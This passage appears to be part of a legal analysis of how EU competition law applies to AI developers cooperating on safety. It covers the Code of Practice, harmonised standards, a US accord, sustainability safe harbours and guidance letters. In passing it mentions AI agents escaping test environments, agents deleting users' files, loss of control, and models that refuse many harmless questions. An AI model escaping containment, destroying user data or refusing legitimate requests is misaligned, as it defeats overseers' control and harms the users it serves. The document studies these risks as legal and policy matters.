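OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

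### Legal effect of the Code

Until a harmonised standard is available, a provider can use the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that refuses to sign must still meet the same duties and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties, and it must take their commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. This power comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Article 101 of the Treaty.

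The Commission can also give a code general validity throughout the EU by legal act. Even this would not necessarily make the Code compulsory in the sense of the *Ladbroke* judgment, because an authority would still have to decide whether the rules left developers any choice.

### Signing, following and agreeing

**Signing the Code.** A signatory makes its commitments to the public authorities, not to its competitors. Even if it signs partly because its competitors have signed, it does not infringe Article 101 by doing so. The position would be different if competing developers privately agreed that none of them would sign unless the Commission removed a particular safety measure. They could lobby together to have the measure removed, but jointly refusing to adopt it would go beyond lobbying.

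A developer faces the least competition-law risk when it follows the Code's measures independently. If several developers make their models safer in similar ways because each follows the same public document, their conduct is parallel but not coordinated.

Developers that agree with rivals on how to apply the Code of Practice could not claim that the law compelled them to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, and even signatories have many decisions to make. Under the Safety and Security chapter, for instance, each signatory defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, so an agreement between developers on these levels would be their own choice.

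The chapter encourages some cooperation, recognising the advantages of sharing methods and infrastructure for testing models. That may help developers explain why they are working together, but it does not exempt them from the ordinary rules on joint research and information exchange. A recital of the AI Act also states that the Act does not affect practices prohibited by EU competition law, and the Treaty ranks above the Act in any case.

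The signatories can discuss the Code with the AI Office in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. This should make the meetings safer, since an official can stop an improper conversation and participants can't easily deny what was discussed. But an official also chaired the Italian quota committee, so this safeguard may not be enough. The table below lists possible limits, inferred from the general rules because no authority has assessed the taskforce.

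| Subject | Probably acceptable | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Asking the AI Office which incidents are serious enough | Agreeing not to report anything below a level the developers choose |
| Model tests | Comparing published methods | Agreeing that nobody will test more than the Code requires |
| Levels of risk | Explaining a level that a developer has already published | Settling on a common level before anyone publishes |
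| Notification of new models | Asking how early the AI Office needs to know | Telling the others when the next model will be ready |

The second row resembles the *Car Emissions* case, in which the carmakers avoided competing to do more than the law required. AI developers could infringe Article 101 in the same way even if they all complied with the AI Act.

If the AI Office publishes its own interpretation after a meeting, each developer can follow it independently. A developer with a question that would reveal its plans should ask the AI Office privately. The others could then read the answer without learning who asked or why.

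### Harmonised standards under Article 40

A harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than the Code. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system or model that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Using the standard is voluntary.

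In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and its sister organisation for electrical engineering, CENELEC, to prepare standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, set up in 2021, does the technical work. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to draft the texts and vote on the results.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from businesses or consultancies. This is common in standard-setting, since companies have much of the expertise and can afford to send people to meetings for years. But it means that competitors regularly meet to write rules for their own products.

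JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including the option to publish a standard without a final formal vote if it had passed the previous vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

The delay was one reason for the AI Omnibus, a law that took effect in summer 2026 and amended the AI Act. It postponed the duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as toys, the new date is August 2028. Constantin reports that the Omnibus did not change the duties for models with systemic risk.

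Frontier developers, whose duties already apply, cannot rely on JTC 21's main standards to show that their models comply, because the 2023 request concerned high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. They need the Code or their own evidence. They may still care about the committee's work, because their business customers build high-risk systems on their models and will want models that make the standards easy to follow.

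### *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org*

Two judgments have brought harmonised standards closer to legislation. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed stone it had used for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building, and repairs cost about €1.5 million. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the European standard for such stone.

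The Court of Justice could interpret the standard only if it was part of EU law. The Court held that it was, even though a private organisation had written it and compliance was voluntary. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published the reference, and products that met the standard benefited from a legal presumption. But the Court also found that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract.

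*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) arose after two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on the safety of toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the standards were part of EU law, and people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law that affects them.

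A small AI developer may be able to read a harmonised standard without paying for it. This helps meet the condition of effective access for industry-set standards, though the developer may still need a patent licence or an expensive test.

### Are the participants still exposed?

The two judgments support the argument that a company on JTC 21 is helping to write EU law more strongly than the argument that Article 101 therefore does not apply. They concern the legal status of the finished text, not the conduct of the companies that negotiated it. European standards bodies are also subject to competition law to the extent that they are undertakings or associations of undertakings.

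The earlier dispute about cement supports the same conclusion. Although the Commission had requested the standard, EMC lost for lack of evidence, not because the standard was immune from competition law.

Suppose experts from developers A, B and C meet before a vote and agree to support a measure of accuracy that their systems can pass and D's cannot. Neither the Commission's request nor the AI Act requires this. If the Commission later publishes a reference to the standard, A, B and C could argue that a public authority approved the content. That might make the content harder to challenge, but it would not justify their secret agreement to exclude D. It would also matter whether the Commission knew why they chose the measure.

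D could complain to a competition authority. It could also ask its government to object formally to the standard, which can lead the Commission to withdraw the reference. The second route might be easier, since it depends on whether the standard meets the requirements of the AI Act and D would not have to prove collusion.

A company that only attends the standard-setting meetings, argues for a technical solution and votes on it faces little competition-law risk if the procedure is open. It faces even less risk if it independently follows the finished standard.

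### The White House accord

The American accord of September 2026, which President Trump signed himself, is a good test of how much a foreign government's support matters in the EU. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement.

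Although Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", according to Rugaber and colleagues, Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the commitments. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticises the accord for letting the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This freedom also means they could not claim in the EU that the accord compelled them.

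A political leader's involvement does not change this. In 2001, during the crisis over mad cow disease, French farmers' and slaughterers' federations agreed on minimum prices for cattle and limits on imports. France's agriculture minister had encouraged the agreement, but the European Commission fined the federations. In 2006, the General Court upheld the finding of an infringement but reduced the fines. The Commission relies on this judgment in its Guidelines.

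The companies would need a defence only if they used the accord to agree on something more restrictive than audits, such as a common limit on what their models may do. Duball reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the meeting that developers were "moving together as one". He was probably just expressing enthusiasm, but the phrase could be read as a sign of coordination between competitors.

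Signing in Washington would not exempt the companies from Article 101, which the EU can apply if they implement an agreement in the EU or if it has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects there. In 2022 the General Court rejected an argument that the Commission had misapplied these tests to a cartel of cargo airlines, according to Brick Court Chambers' *EU Court upholds Commission's second air cargo decision fining Cargolux Airlines* (2022). In February 2026 the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission could penalise the airlines for conduct affecting flights into Europe from other countries (Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*).

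The airlines also argued that foreign governments had forced them to coordinate their surcharges. Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call* explains that only SAS Cargo had any success with this defence before the General Court, and only for routes from Thailand, where the aviation department had set the surcharge itself. The court rejected the defence for routes from places such as Hong Kong, Japan, India and Singapore. Foreign law can therefore protect companies, but only if it leaves them no choice.

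The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. The case law suggests the following results for possible American measures on AI.

| American measure | Protection in the EU |
|---|---|
| The accord as signed | None |
| A law that allows developers to agree on a limit | None, as in *Wood Pulp* |
| A law that requires audits but lets developers choose the standard | For having an audit, but not for an agreement on the standard |
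| A law under which an agency sets the limit for every model | Probably, for obeying the limit |

Even in the last case, developers would be protected only as far as the law applied. If it limited the models they could sell in the United States, agreeing to observe the same limit in Europe would be their own decision.

Encouragement to coordinate might still reduce a developer's fine. When the Commission first fined the cargo airlines in 2010, it cut the fines by 15% because the regulatory environment could be seen as encouraging them to coordinate prices. The same reduction would cut a €500 million fine to €425 million, and the developer could still face claims for damages.

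## Sustainability agreements as a model for safety cooperation

Article 101 applies to agreements between competitors even when they serve a public aim or a government encourages them. In 2023 the European Commission added to its Guidelines a chapter on agreements that pursue one such aim, sustainability. This chapter is the closest thing in EU competition law to rules on safety cooperation between AI developers.

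The Commission covered environmental agreements in 2001 but dropped the subject in 2011. Little, Berg and colleagues (2023) write in *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* that the new chapter is much broader than the one from 2001 because it also covers economic and social aims.

The EU has a soft safe harbour for ordinary technical standards as well as one for sustainability standards. Constantin wrote in September 2026, incorrectly, that the sustainability one was the only one the EU had created for competitors' standards since 2004. It is more useful for AI safety than the technical one in one respect, because it lets participants bind each other to a standard.

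### Whether AI safety counts as sustainability

The Commission describes sustainable development as society's ability to use today's resources "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements* (Colangelo, 2024) traces this wording to a 1987 UN report. The Commission's concept of sustainable development includes social development and human rights. Its list of possible aims includes reducing pollution, animal welfare and "resilient infrastructure and innovation", and ends with "etc."

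AI safety arguably fits this definition. A model that helped someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid would threaten lives and infrastructure, and a large enough catastrophe would also harm future generations. The economic reasoning fits too. The Commission sees a role for sustainability agreements because companies and consumers often ignore the harm they cause to others, as a developer does when it skips an expensive safety test because most of the benefit would go to strangers.

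On the other hand, the Commission introduced the sustainability chapter as part of its commitment to the European Green Deal, and the chapter's examples concern cereal boxes, tropical fruit, clothing, fatty food and washing machines. If preventing any accident counted as sustainability, makers of almost any product could rely on the chapter. The chapter's list of aims also includes innovation, which a long testing period could delay.

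No authority has decided which AI standards the definition covers. It probably covers a standard that prevents models from helping to build biological weapons. It is less likely to cover one that prevents chatbots from giving bad tax advice, because that looks like ordinary quality control.

Even if AI safety counts as a sustainability objective, the benefit is limited. The European Commission warns that companies cannot escape the prohibition "simply by referring to a sustainability objective". But if they prove that sustainability is the agreement's main aim, and this casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by nature, an authority has to examine its effects before finding a restriction, instead of treating it as a restriction by object. This does not help companies that use sustainability to disguise price-fixing or a limit on output or innovation, so developers would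 still struggle to defend a ceiling on capabilities.

### Agreements outside Article 101

The Commission gives four examples of sustainability agreements that generally fall outside Article 101. The AI equivalents below are inferred.

Where a signatory state has not fully enforced a binding international treaty, competitors may agree to obey the treaty's requirements, such as a ban on child labour, if those requirements are sufficiently precise. The Biological Weapons Convention would probably not qualify as a basis for an AI standard, because it does not specify what developers must test or which models they may release.

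Companies may also agree on their internal conduct, for instance to stop using disposable plastics in their offices. AI developers could similarly agree to give all employees security training. An agreement to limit how much they use their own models for AI research would be different because it would affect innovation, even though that use is internal.

Companies can set up a database of suppliers with good or bad practices, as long as no company is required to buy from or avoid the suppliers listed. AI developers might list data-labelling firms that pay a living wage, or cloud providers with strong security. Competitors can also run joint awareness campaigns, for example about voice-cloning fraud, if they do not jointly advertise specific products.

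### The soft safe harbour

The chapter covers sustainability standards in the most detail. An agreement to phase out a polluting product can count as a standard, but an agreement to limit the participants' output cannot. By analogy, a promise not to release models that fail a safety test could qualify, but a limit of one new model a year probably could not.

A sustainability standard is unlikely to have appreciable negative effects on competition if it meets six conditions:

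1. The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part in selecting the standard.
2. Companies that do not want to take part have no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
3. The standard may bind participants, but they remain free to go further.
4. Participants exchange commercially sensitive information only where this is objectively necessary and proportionate for the standard.
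5. Everyone has effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, and outsiders can adopt the standard later.
6. The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined share is at most 20% of every market it affects.

Condition 3 is the main difference between sustainability standards and ordinary standards, which members must be free to ignore. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) calls it a "step change". AI developers could promise each other to meet a minimum level of safety and still be within the safe harbour, if their standard counts as a sustainability standard.

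The "or" in condition 6 means that companies with more than 20% of the market can still qualify. In one of the Commission's examples, producers with 100% of the breakfast cereal market agree to use smaller boxes. Prices fall slightly, and customers get the same amount of cereal.

The market share option was missing from the 2022 draft, which also required a system for monitoring compliance. The final version treats such a system only as a point in the agreement's favour. Little and colleagues criticise the Commission for not defining a "significant" price increase. The Commission says only that this depends on the product and the market.

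### A testing standard for C and D

Suppose developers C and D promise each other not to release a model until it passes an independent laboratory's tests of whether it helps with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and suppose this agreement counts as a sustainability standard. C has 12% of the hypothetical market for model access and D has 8%, so their combined share is exactly at the 20% limit. The table also shows what would change if A and B joined, bringing the combined share to 80%.

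| Condition | C and D | All four developers |
|---|---|---|
| Open procedure | They must let A, B and smaller developers help to choose the tests | They must let smaller developers do so |
| No duty for outsiders | Met if they do not press cloud providers to refuse untested models | Same, but pressure would be more effective |
| Freedom to go further | Each may test more or set a stricter pass mark | Same |
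| No unnecessary exchange of data | The laboratory tells the other developer only that a released model passed | Same |
| Fair access | Any developer can use the laboratory for the same fee | Same, and delays at the laboratory would matter more |
| Market share, or price and quality | Met through market share | Met only if price and quality do not suffer significantly |

C and D's combined market share is already at the safe harbour's limit. Unlike the research block exemption, the safe harbour has no grace period, so if D gained one more percentage point, C and D would have to show that the standard did not significantly harm price or quality. The Commission counts all their sales in the market, including sales of models they never had to test.

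Their agreement would do little for safety. The Commission makes a similar point about washing machines. If only two of ten manufacturers abandon their polluting models, customers can still buy such models from the other eight. Conventus Law notes that wider participation increases a standard's benefits but will probably take companies above 20%.

If all four joined, the price condition might not be a problem. Suppose they together earn €8 billion a year in this market and each tests two models a year at €10 million per model. Testing would cost €80 million in total, so prices would rise by 1% if customers paid for all of it. D has less revenue than A, so the cost would take up a larger share of it.

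The Commission describes a fair-wage label that covers 85% of clothing sold in the EU. It estimates that the label could raise the price of a shirt by 2% at most, and studies find no measurable increase in average prices. The Commission concludes that the agreement is unlikely to have appreciable negative effects.

The quality condition is harder to meet. Customers would have to wait for new models, and a model might pass the biology test only by refusing many harmless questions. The developers could reduce the second problem by also measuring how often models refuse legitimate requests.

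### Three kinds of consumer benefit

If the four developers fall outside the safe harbour and need an exemption under Article 101(3), they must show that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. "Consumers" means all direct and indirect customers, including people who use another company's software built on the developers' models. The Commission accepts three kinds of benefit.

**Use value** is what customers gain from the product itself. Organic vegetables may taste better, and a safer AI agent may be less likely to delete its user's files.

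Customers may also value a product's effect on other people, which the Commission calls individual non-use value. Some buyers pay more for furniture made from sustainably grown wood, although it is no more comfortable. A company might also pay more for an AI model that is less useful to terrorists. Surveys can measure what customers say they would pay, but their answers may differ from what they do when they buy. The Commission tells companies not to project their own preferences onto consumers. People who have spent years working on AI safety could easily make this mistake.

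**Collective benefits** reach a wider group whether or not individual customers care about them. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, so the Commission can count their share of that benefit. It usually could not count the environmental benefits of sustainable cotton for European buyers if those benefits occur only where the cotton is grown.

For collective benefits to count, the customers in the relevant market must substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or be part of that group. AI users are part of humanity, so they seem to meet the literal wording. But the Commission considers a substantial overlap less likely when the benefits are spread across a large section of society. It also counts only the customers' share of the benefits, which must outweigh the harm they suffer, either alone or combined with the other two kinds of benefit.

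In a simplified example, one billion of the world's eight billion people use the four developers' models. The testing standard reduces the annual chance of a catastrophe costing €1 trillion by one percentage point. This reduces expected damage by €10 billion a year, or €1.25 per person worldwide.

| Effect of the standard | Per user per year |
|---|---|
| Share of the prevented damage | +€1.25 |
| Higher prices and later models | −€2.00 |
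| Net effect | −€0.75 |

The standard costs users €2 billion and saves the world €10 billion, but it fails the test because users themselves end up worse off. If reliable surveys showed that the average user would pay another €1 a year to protect other people, the average user would gain €0.25 overall and the standard would pass.

### Where the analogy is weakest

The example depends on an estimate of how much the standard reduces the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can check. If the reduction were only a hundredth of a percentage point, each user's share of the benefit would fall from €1.25 to about one cent. Measuring whether a river is cleaner is much easier than measuring whether a test has prevented an event that has never happened.

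The Commission requires benefits to be "objective, concrete and verifiable". It accepts evidence without exact figures if the evidence shows a clear and more than marginal benefit to consumers, and it particularly values reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations. A trial showing how much a model helps beginners to make a pathogen would be useful evidence, but a chief executive's estimate of the risk of extinction would not.

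On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the EU would arrange talks with the major AI developers on how public authorities could support their efforts to slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). The speech shows political support but adds little evidence of the danger, because she relied on statements by the companies' chief executives.

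Stanciuc reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued that competition already gives developers an incentive to build safely. The Commission starts from a similar position on sustainability. It holds that, in principle, each company should decide how to achieve the benefits, and that the market will reward good decisions if customers value them. An agreement may still be indispensable if customers cannot judge the benefits, or if the first company to act would bear costs that its competitors avoid. Both conditions seem plausible in AI, but developers would have to prove them.

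Developers would also have to explain why the AI Act is not enough. The Commission does not regard an agreement as indispensable for meeting obligations that the law already places on each company. Since the Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, a joint standard would have to aim substantially higher, or achieve the same goal faster or more cheaply where the law leaves room for this.

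The small number of leading AI developers is less of an obstacle to an exemption than it seems, because the Commission's washing machine example involves almost the whole industry. In the example, manufacturers agree to stop selling their least efficient machines, which make up about 35% of sales. The average buyer of such a machine pays at least €40 to €70 more for a more efficient one but recovers the extra cost within one to two years through lower bills. The Commission thinks the agreement would probably qualify for an exemption because the manufacturers still compete on price and innovation.

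Unlike the washing machine agreement, which removes old models, an AI testing standard delays new ones. Releasing better models quickly is one of the main ways AI developers compete, so the standard would affect competition between them. The subscribers in the American lawsuit described by Stan already argue that slower progress makes AI services less valuable.

Suppose testing takes six weeks and each developer releases a model every six months. If developers work on the next model during the tests, customers receive each model six weeks late. If developers wait for the results before continuing, the delays add up, and the fourth model arrives 24 weeks late. The Commission requires benefits that arrive late to be larger to make up for the wait, but it does not explain how to value a product that arrives late.

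### What an AI safety chapter would need to change

An equivalent chapter for AI would first need to define its scope narrowly. It could cover specific severe dangers, such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems. If it covered "safety" in general, developers could use it to justify agreements on almost any feature of a chatbot.

An exemption for safety cooperation would also need different rules on evidence. The Commission could accept tests of what a model can do instead of an estimate of how often catastrophes will happen, and ask the AI Office or independent scientists to review the results. Since their judgment might be wrong, the exemption should expire after a year or two unless new evidence supports it.

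The 20% option would be of little use to the leading developers. For larger groups, the chapter could instead require an independent laboratory, a vote for smaller developers, and the right to release a model as soon as it passes. It could also set a maximum testing period, so that delays at the laboratory do not unofficially limit how fast AI is developed.

Counting benefits for people who are not customers would be the hardest change. Mills & Reeve notes that the Commission's approach is narrower than that of other competition authorities. In Britain, for example, companies can count the benefits of a climate agreement for all consumers in the country. But the Commission may not be free to do the same. Article 101(3) itself requires a fair share for consumers, and the Commission partly bases its overlap rule on court judgments, including *MasterCard*. A court could therefore void an agreement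 that the Commission had promised to accept.

A new chapter might not increase cooperation much. Some companies said the 2023 Guidelines discouraged them from considering any sustainability projects with competitors, according to PYMNTS (2023). AI developers could be similarly cautious if the Commission gave them a long list of conditions and left the important terms undefined.

As a smaller change, the Commission could keep the rule on consumer benefits and state that developers may bind each other to minimum tests for severe dangers, provided that the tests do not significantly raise prices, reduce quality or delay releases. This would extend the most useful part of the sustainability safe harbour to AI. This protection would not cover a test that takes many months, even if the danger justified the delay.

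## Getting assurance from the Commission before cooperating

Developers unsure whether their cooperation is legal might prefer to ask an authority first. In September 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks between competitors. Two days later, according to Stan, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation.

In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about something much wider, an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

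The European Commission can give companies some assurance by sending them an informal guidance letter or formally finding that Article 101 does not apply to their agreement. Neither tool can make an unlawful agreement lawful, as an American waiver might. Amodei's essay did not mention Europe. Constantin commented that nobody had asked the EU for a waiver and that it had none to grant, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. This is right about exemptions, but even they couldn't make an unlawful agreement lawful, since an agreement had to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3) to get one.

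### Informal guidance letters

The 2022 *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* sets two conditions for a guidance letter. The agreement must raise a question that EU law, court judgments and published guidance do not answer clearly. A public answer must also add to legal certainty. To judge this, the Commission may consider the product's economic importance, the size of the investment, how common such agreements are likely to become, its own priorities and the EU's interests.

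AI safety cooperation would probably meet both conditions. No decision deals with it, and von der Leyen's promise of talks with developers about a slowdown suggests the Commission cares about the subject. But nobody has a right to a letter, and the Commission will write one only if doing so fits its enforcement priorities.

Any company that has made or intends to make the agreement can ask the Commission for assurance, and so can an association of companies. The Frontier Model Forum probably qualifies as one. The Commission does not answer hypothetical questions, so the companies' plans must be fairly advanced. It normally refuses if a similar question is pending before the Court of Justice, or if the agreement is already the subject of proceedings before the Commission, a national competition authority or a court in a member state. The lawsuit in California would not be a reason to refuse,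 but a similar claim in a German court would be.

The letter does not bind the EU courts, national courts or national authorities, so customers could still sue the developers for damages. Under the notice, the Commission may examine the agreement again, but in principle it will not fine applicants that relied on the letter in good faith. This is less assurance than Steptoe describes when it writes that the Commission will not investigate unless circumstances change. A developer that joins the agreement later is not an applicant and might not have the protection from fines.

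A letter also depends on the facts that the companies supply. It has no effect if those facts turn out to be materially wrong, and the companies cannot rely on it in good faith once the facts have materially changed. For example, if developers tell the Commission that a joint safety test takes three weeks, and a year later it takes ten, they may have lost their protection without noticing.

Asking the Commission also carries some risk. Companies can withdraw a request at any time, but the Commission keeps the information and may use it to open an investigation. Stan reports that the claimants in the American lawsuit present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent. The Commission publishes its letters, so claimants could read those too. Companies can reduce the risk by first discussing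 a possible request informally and confidentially with officials.

### The letters of July 2025

The Commission hardly ever used the 2004 version of the notice because it interpreted the requirements strictly, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (2022). When the new version appeared, the competition scholar Ünekbas (2022) doubted in *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table* that it would improve matters much. The Commission issued the first two letters under the new version on 9 July 2025, almost three years after it appeared.

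One letter went to BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Thyssenkrupp, which makes car parts. Connected cars use standards such as 5G, and their makers need licences for the patents these standards require. The four companies wanted to form the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group to negotiate these licences together. This could save costs and prevent lawsuits, but companies that buy together can also form a cartel to push prices down. Germany's competition authority had said in June 2024 that it would tolerate the group on certain conditions, and Noerr's *Update on licensing negotiation groups* (2025) explains that the Commission's letter largely repeats them.

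The other letter went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group. It concerned straddle and shuttle carriers, the vehicles that move containers around a port. Most in European ports run on diesel. Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025) says operators hesitated to buy electric ones because they cost much more and different suppliers' charging equipment was incompatible. APM Terminals and other operators planned to pool part of their future demand and agree on minimum technical specifications. This would give suppliers a better idea of how many vehicles they could sell.

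The Commission had no concerns about either agreement, provided that the companies respected the following conditions.

| Subject | Car makers' patent licences | Port operators' vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 15% of total demand for the patents or standards, where these are not specific to cars | A cap on the volume bought together |
| Voluntary participation | Other car makers and component suppliers can join; patent holders can refuse to negotiate with the group or stop at any time | Other operators can join on fair terms; each can still buy independently |
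| Information exchange | Only what the negotiations require, and nothing commercially sensitive | Only what the agreement strictly requires |

The 15% limit has some flexibility. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), the group's members have more than 15% of the market for the final products, but the Commission considered the effect there negligible because licences are such a small part of a product's cost. Marchal reports in *European Commission clarifies rules for licencing negotiation groups* that, for the same reason, the Commission did not expect a restriction of competition even if the group went above 15%. The port letter has no market-share limit, only the cap on pooled demand, according to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025). The letter applies for five years throughout the European Economic Area.

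Both groups made their requests in December 2024 and waited about seven months, which Steptoe calls relatively quick. For AI developers, that could be longer than the time between two model releases.

The letters are also weak precedents for AI. They concern what competitors buy, whereas a joint safety test would affect what developers sell and when. Mondaq's *European Commission guidance letter on licensing standard essential patents* adds that the car makers' letter does not apply directly even to other licensing groups. AI developers can use that letter mainly as a list of safeguards that the Commission likes.

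### Letters in an emergency

Crowell & Moring found no sign that the Commission issued any guidance letters between 2004 and the Covid-19 pandemic. During the pandemic, it sent two about cooperation in healthcare. In April 2020, the Commission wrote to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, about a plan to prevent shortages of hospital medicines for Covid-19 patients. The Commission accepted the plan because it was temporary, any manufacturer could join, and the companies would exchange only the confidential information they needed.

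The Commission withdrew its special rules for the pandemic in October 2022. Its new informal guidance notice also covers crises, according to CDE Almería's *Commission adopts a more flexible antitrust informal guidance notice*. A request made in an emergency therefore has to meet the ordinary conditions, and the Commission promises only to try to respond within "a reasonable time".

If an AI agent escapes from a test, developers may have only hours to warn each other, so they would do better to ask the Commission about an emergency procedure in advance. To show that their question is not hypothetical, they could submit a finished alert form and a draft contract with the trustee that would pass on the warnings.

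### Findings of inapplicability

Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to adopt a formal decision that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, either because the agreement does not restrict competition or because it meets the conditions for an exemption. National courts and authorities may not contradict Commission decisions, so such a decision would protect developers much better than a letter, although the EU courts could still annul it.

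Companies cannot apply for such a decision. The Commission adopts one on its own initiative, in exceptional cases and only if the EU's public interest requires it. As of October 2022, it had apparently never done so, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog. Developers could suggest one to officials, and a new kind of agreement that affects public safety seems a reasonable candidate. But the Commission would probably want some experience with AI safety agreements first.

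### What a request could contain

As of early December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have asked the Commission for guidance. A developer may have approached officials without this becoming public, because such contacts are confidential.

Suppose developers A, B, C and D want an independent laboratory to test whether their unreleased models help with biological weapons or escape from an isolated test environment. The left-hand column below follows the notice, and the right-hand column is invented.

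| Part of the request | Draft content |
|---|---|
| Applicants | A, B, C and D, with one contact address |
| Facts and documents | Draft contract with the laboratory; description, cost and length of each test; planned start in nine months |
| Question 1 | May the laboratory warn the other developers about a danger it finds in an unreleased model? |
| Question 2 | May the developers promise each other not to release a model that fails? |
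| Why the questions are new | The Guidelines have no chapter on safety, and no judgment deals with warnings of this kind |
| Why a public answer would help | Millions of people use the models, and other developers want to run similar tests |
| Applicants' own assessment | Combined share of 80% of model access; likely effects on price, quality and release dates; reasons why a less restrictive test would not work |
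| Other proceedings | Declaration that, to their knowledge, no authority or court in the EU is examining the agreement |
| Business secrets | Names of unreleased models and details of the tests, clearly marked |

The developers should also mention the American lawsuit, although the notice does not clearly require it. If they left it out and the Commission later considered it relevant, they would find it harder to claim that they had supplied full information.

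The request should describe the safeguards precisely enough for the Commission to make them conditions of its letter:

1. Any developer can join on the same terms, and members can leave.
2. Members can run stricter tests and can release a model as soon as it passes.
3. A warning describes the danger and how to check for it, but not the model's other scores, its price or its release date.
4. Only a clean team at each company receives the warnings.
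5. The laboratory has four weeks to finish its tests. If it takes longer, the developer can use another qualified laboratory.
6. The agreement ends after two years, and the members report any delays to the Commission every six months.

The combined share of 80% would be the main weakness. The developers could point out that the port letter sets no limit on market share, and that testing raised prices by only about 1% in the earlier example. But a failed test could keep a model off the market for months, whereas patent licences do not delay the sale of a car.

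The Commission can choose to answer only part of a request. It might well approve the warnings and say nothing about the promise not to release, and a partial answer like that would still be useful. Asking it to approve a ceiling on capabilities would be unwise, because it would probably refuse and would then have a detailed description of a possible restriction by object.

### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

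The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, which abolished individual exemptions. It began evaluating the regulation in March 2022 and consulted the public on possible changes from 10 July to 2 October 2025, according to the Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and consult the European Parliament late that year, with agreement among the member states to follow from 2027. There was no sign of an adopted proposal by early December 2026, so the timetable has probably slipped.

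Even a quick revision might not help AI developers. In its call for evidence, the European Commission (2025) named two main areas for change: its own procedures and the risk that authorities enforce the rules differently. Neither implies a return to individual exemptions. Developers could still use the negotiations to ask for a deadline for guidance letters, or for a right to apply for a finding under Article 10.

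### Guidance or legislation

The case for relying on guidance is that most safety cooperation needs no special permission. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that American developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate about a waiver suggests. Several antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted authorities to answer companies' questions through "business review letters", which resemble the Commission's guidance letters. One stressed that replies should be prompt. Another preferred guidance to an exemption because authorities can easily revise or withdraw it when the technology changes.

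Guidance also makes companies describe what they intend to do, whereas a broad exemption could cover agreements that nobody has examined. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the demand for an American exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

The argument for legislation starts from the limits of a Commission letter, which cannot allow an agreement that breaks Article 101, stop customers from suing, or make a reckless developer join. One expert surveyed by the Chamber concluded that major developers lack the incentives to keep AI safe and that governments should regulate it in advance. Amodei also turned to legislation in November.

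The EU would face an obstacle that Congress does not if it tried to exempt AI safety agreements by law, because the EU's prohibition on anticompetitive agreements is in the Treaty. The EU does have such an exemption for farmers, who may restrict competition if sustainability standards require it. Steptoe reports that in July 2025 the Commission used it to approve a plan by French wine producers to publish guide prices for sustainably produced bulk wine. That exemption is possible because the Treaty lets the EU decide how far competition rules apply to agriculture, and the Treaty has no similar provision for AI.

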